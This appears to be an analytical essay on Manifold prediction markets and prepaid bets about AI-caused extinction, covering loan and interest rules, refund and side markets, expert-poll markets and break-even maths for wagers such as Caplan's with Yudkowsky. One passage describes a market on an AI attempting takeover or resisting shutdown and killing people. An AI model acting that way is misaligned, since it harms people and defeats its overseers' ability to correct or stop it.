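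The return of loans is an even weaker test, because the only known price from well after they returned is 14%, in the market for 2100. Under the April 2026 rules, a NO buyer who wants 5% a year needs a price above about 21% in that market, so loans wouldn't lead her to buy at 14%. A buyer who would accept 2% a year needs a price above only about 1%. The rise of one or two points since early 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the effect of loans.

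Randall's market would be a much better test. Now that loans are back, even a trader who wants a 5% return should buy NO in that market at any price above 1%. If the price has stayed at 5% or risen since mid-2025, traders are passing up a good return on NO, perhaps because they have reached their borrowing limits or doubt that Manifold will last.

Volume and trader numbers might have shown whether people joined or left when the rules changed. For the main extinction markets, the only known figures are the June 2026 totals for Dillard's market, which don't show how many traders arrived in the month after loans returned.

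The effects of the January 2026 changes would be hard to measure even with daily prices, because Manifold revised its rules several times within days. Many markets about 2025 events had also just resolved, which gave traders mana to spend regardless of the loan terms.

AnonUser, a trader who mostly bets on US politics, described how his behaviour changed. He had been borrowing about 125% of his net worth and accepting bets with an expected gain of at least 1.8%. When the free loans stopped in January, he raised his minimum to 4%. After they returned, he still had Ṁ126,000 in loans against a net worth of Ṁ121,000, which was over the new limit. He saw a return of more than 5% in a three-year market but had no mana to invest. His reaction matches what the theory of waiting costs predicts, though he is only one trader and wasn't writing about extinction.

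### Loans or interest

*Problems with Manifold's Loan System* (brod, 2026) argues that loans can reduce the cost of waiting but never remove it. brod's example is a bet of Ṁ100 on a fair coin that pays out after a week, made by a trader who values mana 1% less for each day of delay. Without loans, the bet is worth −Ṁ6.80 to her. Daily loans of 1% improve this only to −Ṁ6.60, because they just change when payments happen. Interest of 1% a day improves it to −Ṁ0.07, since it pays her for waiting.

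A week is too short to show how much loans can help an extinction market. For a trader who discounts the future by 5% a year, a fair Ṁ100 bet that ends in 2100 is worth −Ṁ97.50 without loans. With loans of 1% a day, it is worth −Ṁ1.40, because she gets nearly all her mana back within a year and doesn't have to repay it until 2100. brod is right that the loss never reaches zero, but here it comes close. *Margin loans are good* makes a similar, more general point. At 1% a day, mana is out of use for roughly 100 days, however far away the deadline is.

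That result assumes she can keep borrowing. Manifold now limits a free user's total loans to 100% of her equity and her loans on any one market to 5%, so borrowing the maximum on twenty markets brings her to the total limit. After that, a loan against NO shares for 2100 uses part of the limit that she could have used for a market resolving next month, so long-term bets again keep her from making shorter ones. The user Irigi argued that a total limit without interest pushes people into short-term markets, where they collect their profits sooner and can borrow again.

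AhronMaline, another user, thought the old loans had worked because they were slow. Traders could build up large loans only by holding shares for a long time, which gave them a reason to keep large sums of mana in long-term markets. With loans on demand, anyone could borrow the maximum at once and spend it on short-term bets. SG replied that this was why Manifold had paired margin loans with interest, which it then withdrew. When another user asked for evidence that long-term markets were inaccurate, SG answered that "things can always be better!"

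Critics of the loans worried more about debt, including the abandoned accounts that came up in the argument over Robin's post. They thought loans made long-term markets look busier without making them more attractive, since some bettors would never pay. travis reported that he owed more on several positions than he could get by selling the shares, so he would have to pay to get out.

Many YES holders in Randall's market must have owed more than their shares were worth if they had borrowed heavily. Someone who bought Ṁ1,000 of shares at 25% and borrowed back the full stake would have owed Ṁ800 after selling at 5%. Keeping the shares postponed the debt until 2030, and a holder who expected extinction by then thought she would probably never have to pay it. Some users proposed that Manifold take back such loans at 1% a day, which would make it harder to hold a losing position on credit.

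Ziddletwix, who had a balance of about Ṁ2 million, opposed interest because it was expensive. Manifold would have paid him around Ṁ100,000 a year even if he made no serious forecasts. Loans, by contrast, cost Manifold mana only when an account ends up in debt. He also doubted that small differences in expected profit kept people out of long-term markets. He thought the bigger problems were the lack of feedback and uncertainty about whether Manifold would still exist in 2029. Neither loans nor interest can solve those problems, which are much worse in a market on the year 2100.

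Even interest paid in real money doesn't fully remove the discount. A trader in the UFO market pointed out that Kalshi paid interest, yet its contract on the winner of the 2024 presidential election traded at around 97 cents for days after the result was clear, with payment only two months away.

brod proposed higher rates for smaller accounts, such as 30% a year for people with less than Ṁ10,000 and 3% for those with more than Ṁ1 million. This would compensate the traders who are shortest of mana and keep the total cost down. It would also help ordinary users compete with the few rich ones who may be holding extinction prices in place.

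The timing of interest payments matters even more for extinction markets. Manifold first let traders sell the extra shares they earned as interest, then moved the payment to the market's resolution and limited it to the winning side. A NO holder who survived until 2100 would have collected more than seventy years of interest, while a YES holder would have got nothing whether or not extinction happened. Daily interest in mana would reach the YES holder while she was alive to use it, and she would never have to repay it as she would a loan. SG rejected daily mana payments because they were too easy to exploit. brod had described how someone could buy a cheap share, push its price up just before the daily payment, collect interest on the inflated value and sell two minutes later.

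## Bets designed to pay without waiting for extinction

Loans return a trader's mana sooner, but they don't let anybody collect on extinction. Several Manifold users have therefore written markets that someone worried about AI could win while still alive. These are the main ones:

| Market | What traders bet on | Ends | Last known price | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's | Changes in the market's own price | Start of 2027 | 13% (early 2025) | unknown |
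| Metastable's | Yudkowsky's price rising above 21% | Third quarter of 2026 | 12% (June 2026) | 21 traders, about Ṁ2,000 |
| Extinction if superintelligence arrives by 2030 | Changes in the market's own price | Before 2030 | 32% (early 2025) | unknown |
| Isaac King's | What experts will think the risk was | 2100 | 38% (September 2025) | 17 traders, Ṁ388 |
| AI expert survey | A median above 5% for "extremely bad" outcomes | 2027 | 69% (May 2026) | 49 traders, Ṁ3,300 |
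| Daniel Eth's | A failed AI takeover that kills more than 100 people | 2050 | 27% (June 2026) | 54 traders, about Ṁ3,000 |
| Deaths of 5% of humanity | An AI disaster with survivors | 2030 | 5% (March 2025) | 7 traders, Ṁ605 |

The five markets with known figures had a combined volume of a little over Ṁ9,000, compared with Ṁ4.2 million in Dillard's market on 2100.

### A market that ends in a refund

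Yudkowsky has a market on extinction by 2030, which he plans to cancel at the start of 2027. A worried trader is supposed to profit before then by reselling her shares after alarming news. According to the market's description, any profit or loss will show up in her current wealth.

Traders can profit from selling shares before a market resolves, but Manifold takes those profits back if the market resolves N/A. Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, part of the site's early documentation, already said that an N/A resolution reverses profits from selling shares. In Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a user called dreev writes that this "invariably surprises people". Some traders in Yudkowsky's market probably still think they can keep their gains.

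Traders who sell at a profit only get the use of the mana until the market is cancelled in 2027. Suppose a trader buys Ṁ1,000 of YES at 10% and sells it for Ṁ2,000. Her profit of Ṁ1,000 amounts to an interest-free loan. If mana grows by 5% a year elsewhere, that loan was worth Ṁ172 to someone who made the profit in late September 2023, and Ṁ12 to someone who makes it in early October 2026. The cancellation also refunds losses, so a trader who buys at 20% and sells at 10% recovers the difference. Anyone who knows the rule therefore has less reason to correct a wrong price as the cancellation approaches.

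In most markets, a creator who cancelled only after one particular outcome would be cheating. dreev's example is a user who opens a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas, bets everything on YES, and finds an excuse to cancel when they don't come, so that only YES holders could ever win. Yudkowsky's market has the same structure, since it can resolve YES if AI kills everyone before 2027 and otherwise refunds everybody. But extinction would leave no YES holders to pay, so neither side can win anything. The design removes the bias towards NO because NO holders can't profit either. dreev does not object if the creator announces the cancellation in advance, as Yudkowsky did.

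Resolving to a percentage would have let traders keep their profits. If a market resolves to 20%, each YES share pays Ṁ0.20. Yudkowsky could have promised to resolve at the market's price on the last day, but whoever traded last could then have set their own payout. In the deep market from the earlier examples, with the price at 10%, a trader who spends Ṁ20,000 on YES gets 80,000 shares and raises the price to 50%. If the market resolves at 50% before anyone trades against her, she receives Ṁ40,000, and the NO holders pay for it.

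Even if traders could keep their profits, they would mostly be betting on each other. On the last day before a refund, nobody has a financial reason to prefer a price of 5% to one of 50%. A trader on the previous day is trying to predict that arbitrary price, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day, back to the market's opening. The price can still carry information if some people bet what they believe, because others can then profit by predicting how those people will react to the next news. dreev mentions a common defence of cancelled markets, that they are valuable because people can watch the probability change over time. The reply is that traders who expect a cancellation put less work into getting the probability right.

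It is also unclear whether the cancellation will happen. According to Manifold's early documentation, creators could cancel their own markets, and the site's 2024 plan to ban N/A resolutions suggests that they still could when Yudkowsky opened his market. Now he needs a moderator or staff member to cancel it, and neither he nor Manifold appears to have announced what will happen in January. Doubts about the cancellation could have lowered the price a little. A trader who bought NO at Ṁ0.87 and thought the market had a one in five chance of resolving normally in 2030 would expect a profit of about 3% if humanity survived.

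The market on extinction if superintelligence arrives by 2030 copies Yudkowsky's approach and has the same problem. An ordinary conditional market pays the winners if the condition holds and refunds everyone if it fails. This one ends before the date in its question, so unless superintelligence arrives early, traders can only bet on changes in each other's opinions. Its 32% falls between two early-2025 forecasts on Metaculus, where forecasters don't have to buy shares. They put existential risk at 50% if general AI arrived between 2025 and 2030, but gave only a 7% chance that humans would be extinct within five years of its arrival at any date. The three questions are worded differently, and "existential risk" usually covers more than extinction, but the forecasts are too far apart to support any particular figure.

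### Betting on another market's price

Metastable's side market, on whether the price in Yudkowsky's market will be above 21% in the third quarter of 2026, comes closer to what he intended. Either side can win and keep its mana, so someone who expects other people to become more worried about AI can profit from being right. The market was still open in Accrue's *Metastable*, a third-party copy of the user's markets from 10 June 2026. The quarter ended on 30 September, but no result seems to have appeared by early October. The question's title doesn't make clear whether the price has to stay above 21% all quarter or only reach it once.

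The refund in Yudkowsky's market makes the side market easy to manipulate. If his market had the liquidity of the deep market and stood at 13%, spending about Ṁ3,900 on YES would push it just above 21%. Reversing that would take Ṁ19,400 on NO. If the side market had the liquidity of the thin market, Ṁ1,000 spent on YES at 12% would make a profit of almost Ṁ2,000. The manipulator would keep that profit and get the Ṁ3,900 back when Yudkowsky's market was cancelled a few months later. Nobody appears to have tried this, but a YES result would still be weak evidence that opinions had changed, unless the price stayed high for weeks or many different people had bought.

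### Asking the experts

Isaac King, who also created Whales vs Minnows, made a Manifold market that resolves on expert opinion about the risk of extinction. If humanity survives to 2100, he promises to poll philosophers, forecasters, AI professionals and possibly superintelligences that year. He will ask them what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI making humanity extinct, or condemning it to a fate worse than extinction, before 2075. Humanity includes any non-biological successors that people chose to become.

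A pessimist can win this bet even if humanity survives, because the experts may decide that it was lucky. If she buys YES at 38% and they answer 60%, she makes Ṁ0.22 per share. No other market in the table pays people for being right about a danger that never materialised.

Survival still affects the answer she should expect from the experts. Suppose she thinks in 2023 that the risk is equally likely to be 80% or 5%, which averages 42.5%. Humanity is much more likely to reach 2100 if the risk was 5%. If the experts can work out which figure was true, she should expect their answer to average 18%, even if they have no hindsight bias. King's question is slightly different because it is about what people should have concluded in 2023. Experts might still answer 42.5% if they used only the evidence available then, but they would have to ignore the 77 years since.

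One commenter, Camille Perrin, doubted that people polled in 2100 could judge the risk, and expected enormous hindsight bias. She argued that if advanced AI always killed everyone, the poll could take place only in a world that never built it, so the people answering would be biased. Another user replied that people had estimated the risk of the Cuban Missile Crisis without much hindsight bias. When Martin Randall asked what would happen if King were dead by 2100, King answered that whoever resolved the market should repeat his poll as closely as possible.

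The 38% price is far above the 12–14% in the markets on extinction before 2100, even though King's question has an earlier deadline. His question also counts fates worse than extinction, which could explain part of the difference. But his market had so little trading that one person could have caused the whole difference. If the market opened at 50% with Ṁ1,000 of liquidity, a single NO bet of Ṁ277 would have brought the price to 38%.

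Other markets on opinion resolve much sooner. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* depends on the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI, so the winners can expect to collect in 2027. Respondents divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of human-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad, and YES wins if the median for the worst is above 5%. But people tend to give round numbers in surveys, so the median could easily be exactly 5%, which would count as NO. The market's 69% is a forecast of whether the survey median will exceed 5%, and a trader can be good at forecasting that without knowing anything about the risk itself.

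Kendiukhov wrote two markets on whether Yudkowsky will claim to be more than 50%, or more than 90%, sure that AI will kill everyone within a year. If the claim were true, a YES holder would still have up to a year to enjoy the mana. A narrower market, Manifold's *What's My P(doom) in 2025?*, was to resolve to its creator's estimate and stood at 95%, with seven traders and a volume of Ṁ920. The creator, who could also have traded in the market, counted a future as doom if neither humans nor any beings that replaced them got to have long, fun lives.

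### Disasters with survivors

Scrooge McDuck's markets pay on real events and cover several death tolls from AI before 2029. They avoid most of the problem with betting on extinction, because most traders would survive a disaster that killed 10,000 people and could collect their winnings. A disaster counts only if the AI acted maliciously, recklessly or with poor judgement, not if it was following an authorised person's orders. Scrooge McDuck expected deaths from AI to follow a power law, as deaths from plagues and wars roughly do, and hoped the prices would trace the curve.

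In principle, one could extend such a curve to extinction. Suppose traders put the chance of 1,000 deaths at 30% and the chance of 10,000 at 15%. If each further factor of ten halves the chance again, the probability that AI kills all 8 billion people is about 0.25%. If the second price is 24% instead, each factor of ten cuts the chance by only a fifth, and the result is 6.4%. Small errors in the prices can therefore change the result greatly. In early 2025, the market on 10,000 deaths was one percentage point higher than the market on 1,000, and a curve through those two prices would make larger disasters more likely than smaller ones. The busiest market in the series, on 100,000 deaths, had only 28 traders.

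Yudkowsky's comment that an AI which kills 5% of humanity would usually kill everyone raises a more basic objection. If he is right, the risk of extinction can't be extrapolated from the risk of smaller disasters, and a market limited to disasters with survivors mainly estimates the risk of people misusing weaker systems. Another Manifold user asked him what would make AI jump from killing nobody to killing everybody, but no answer appears there. Scrooge McDuck thought that people who predicted such a jump relied too heavily on thought experiments and vague terms.

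Metaculus forecasters also disagreed about the chance that an AI catastrophe which killed a tenth of humanity would go on to kill 95%. In early 2025, their median estimate was 50%, but a quarter of them said 15% or less and another quarter said 87.5% or more. A trader's view on this largely determines how much she can learn about extinction from a market on smaller disasters.

Eth's market tests part of Yudkowsky's argument more directly. Accrue's *Daniel Eth* lists it as a market on whether a botched takeover, or an AI's attempt to avoid shutdown, will kill more than 100 people before 2050. A failed takeover would show that AI systems try to seize power, which is a large part of what Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about. Nobody would be left to collect after a successful one, so the price combines the chance that an AI tries with the chance that it fails, and it can fall as traders become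 more confident in AI's abilities.

The wording of these markets also matters more, because people will be alive to argue about it. After the success of DeepSeek's model wiped around $1 trillion off technology shares in January 2025, someone asked whether that counted as an AI disaster. Most of the markets explicitly excluded such losses, but two didn't, including one on a disaster before 2070 that kills a million people or does $1 trillion of damage. Their creators presumably had more direct damage in mind.

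### Paying the pessimist first

The economist Bryan Caplan solved the problem in 2017 by paying Yudkowsky $100 up front. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. He also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control. If either man dies before then, his heirs may take over his side of the bet.

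Yudkowsky can spend the $100 before the world ends, and if it does end, he never has to repay it. (Manifold's loans also give a trader mana in advance, but only her own stake.) Suppose the pessimist receives $1 now and owes $*k* if humanity survives for *T* years, money earns a real return of *r* a year, and the chance of extinction is *b*. The pessimist expects to gain when

(1 − b) · k < (1 + r)^T

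which makes the break-even probability

b* = 1 − (1 + r)^T / k

The optimist expects to gain when extinction is less likely than the break-even probability. With *k* = 2 and no return on money, that probability is 50%, however long the bet runs. Over the 13 years of Caplan's bet, a return of 2% a year lowers it to 35%, and 5% a year lowers it to 5.7%. At about 5.5% a year, the break-even probability reaches zero, because $100 invested elsewhere would double in the same period. Caplan therefore described the bet as mainly one on real interest rates staying below 5.5%.

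The bet is therefore weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believed in 2017. He stressed in the comments that it didn't necessarily reflect a strong view about the date, and joked that he wanted to use Caplan's winning record to save the world. Yudkowsky had lost two bets of several thousand dollars the year before, on a computer Go match and the US presidential election, while Caplan kept winning his. The economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to pay off a mortgage after the end of the world either. He thought its main value was that two well-known people had made their predictions in public.

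Two later bets used the same method over a much shorter period. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024), Vasco Grilo describes giving €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. Colbourn must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan reports paying $250 to Greg Colburn, apparently the same man, in return for $500, on the terms of the 2017 bet.

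| Bet | Length | Break-even at 0% a year | At 2% | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky (2017) | 13 years | 50% | 35% | 5.7% | below zero |
| Grilo and Colbourn (2024) | 3.7 years | 50% | 46% | 40% | 29% |
| Caplan and Colburn (2026) | just under 4 years | 50% | 46% | 40% | 29% |

Doubling the money in under four years amounts to real interest of about 20% a year. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Grilo's bet, thought Colbourn would have done better to borrow €10,000 and repay around €15,000. Colbourn answered that he had no stable income and couldn't get a bank loan, only loans against cryptocurrency at about 10%, a rate that might rise. He also said his main motive was to show that he was serious. Another commenter objected that bets made for publicity make it harder to tell what people really think. Colbourn replied that he didn't expect to lose money, because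 he saw a 50% chance of never having to repay and thought his investments would more than double if humanity survived.

The pessimist also might not pay. Grilo assumed that his money would otherwise earn 5% a year, so he needed to receive at least 60% of the promised sum, and he expected 90%. Asking for cash as security would defeat the purpose of the bet, because if Colbourn had to lock up €20,000 to receive €10,000, he would have less to spend before extinction than if he had never bet. A house would be better security, since he could keep living in it. One commenter offered a bet on those terms, but Colbourn had heard that a court wouldn't enforce the contract.

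Prepaid bets are even harder to arrange for distant deadlines. Suppose two people made one in 2026 on extinction before 2100, with a break-even probability of 14% to match Dillard's market. At a return of 5% a year, the pessimist's heirs would have to repay 42 times the original sum, adjusted for inflation. Few lenders would trust such a promise, so prepaid bets can't replace the markets for 2100 and beyond.

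Prepaid bets can also be conditional. A commenter on Caplan's post, entirelyuseless, had given Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 in return for an inflation-adjusted $1,000 if someone builds a superintelligence that doesn't share human values and the world survives. Ignoring interest, the bet favors Yudkowsky by his own estimate if he puts the chance of both happening below 1%. Unlike the Manifold market on superintelligence, this bet pays the pessimist in advance, and the optimist could still be alive to collect if he wins.

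Caplan thinks that anyone who took a high risk of extinction seriously would borrow heavily to enjoy the remaining years, and says he has never met a doomer who claimed to be doing so. Scrooge McDuck considers this a poor test of sincerity, because borrowing that much would be a bad bet by Kelly's rule even for someone who expects AI to arrive soon. Colburn's bet is a little more informative than Yudkowsky's. At a return of 5% a year, it makes sense to accept it for the money only if one puts the probability of extinction by 2030 above 40%, about three times the last known price in Yudkowsky's market. But someone who put the probability at 13% might still accept, since $250 is a small price for publicity.
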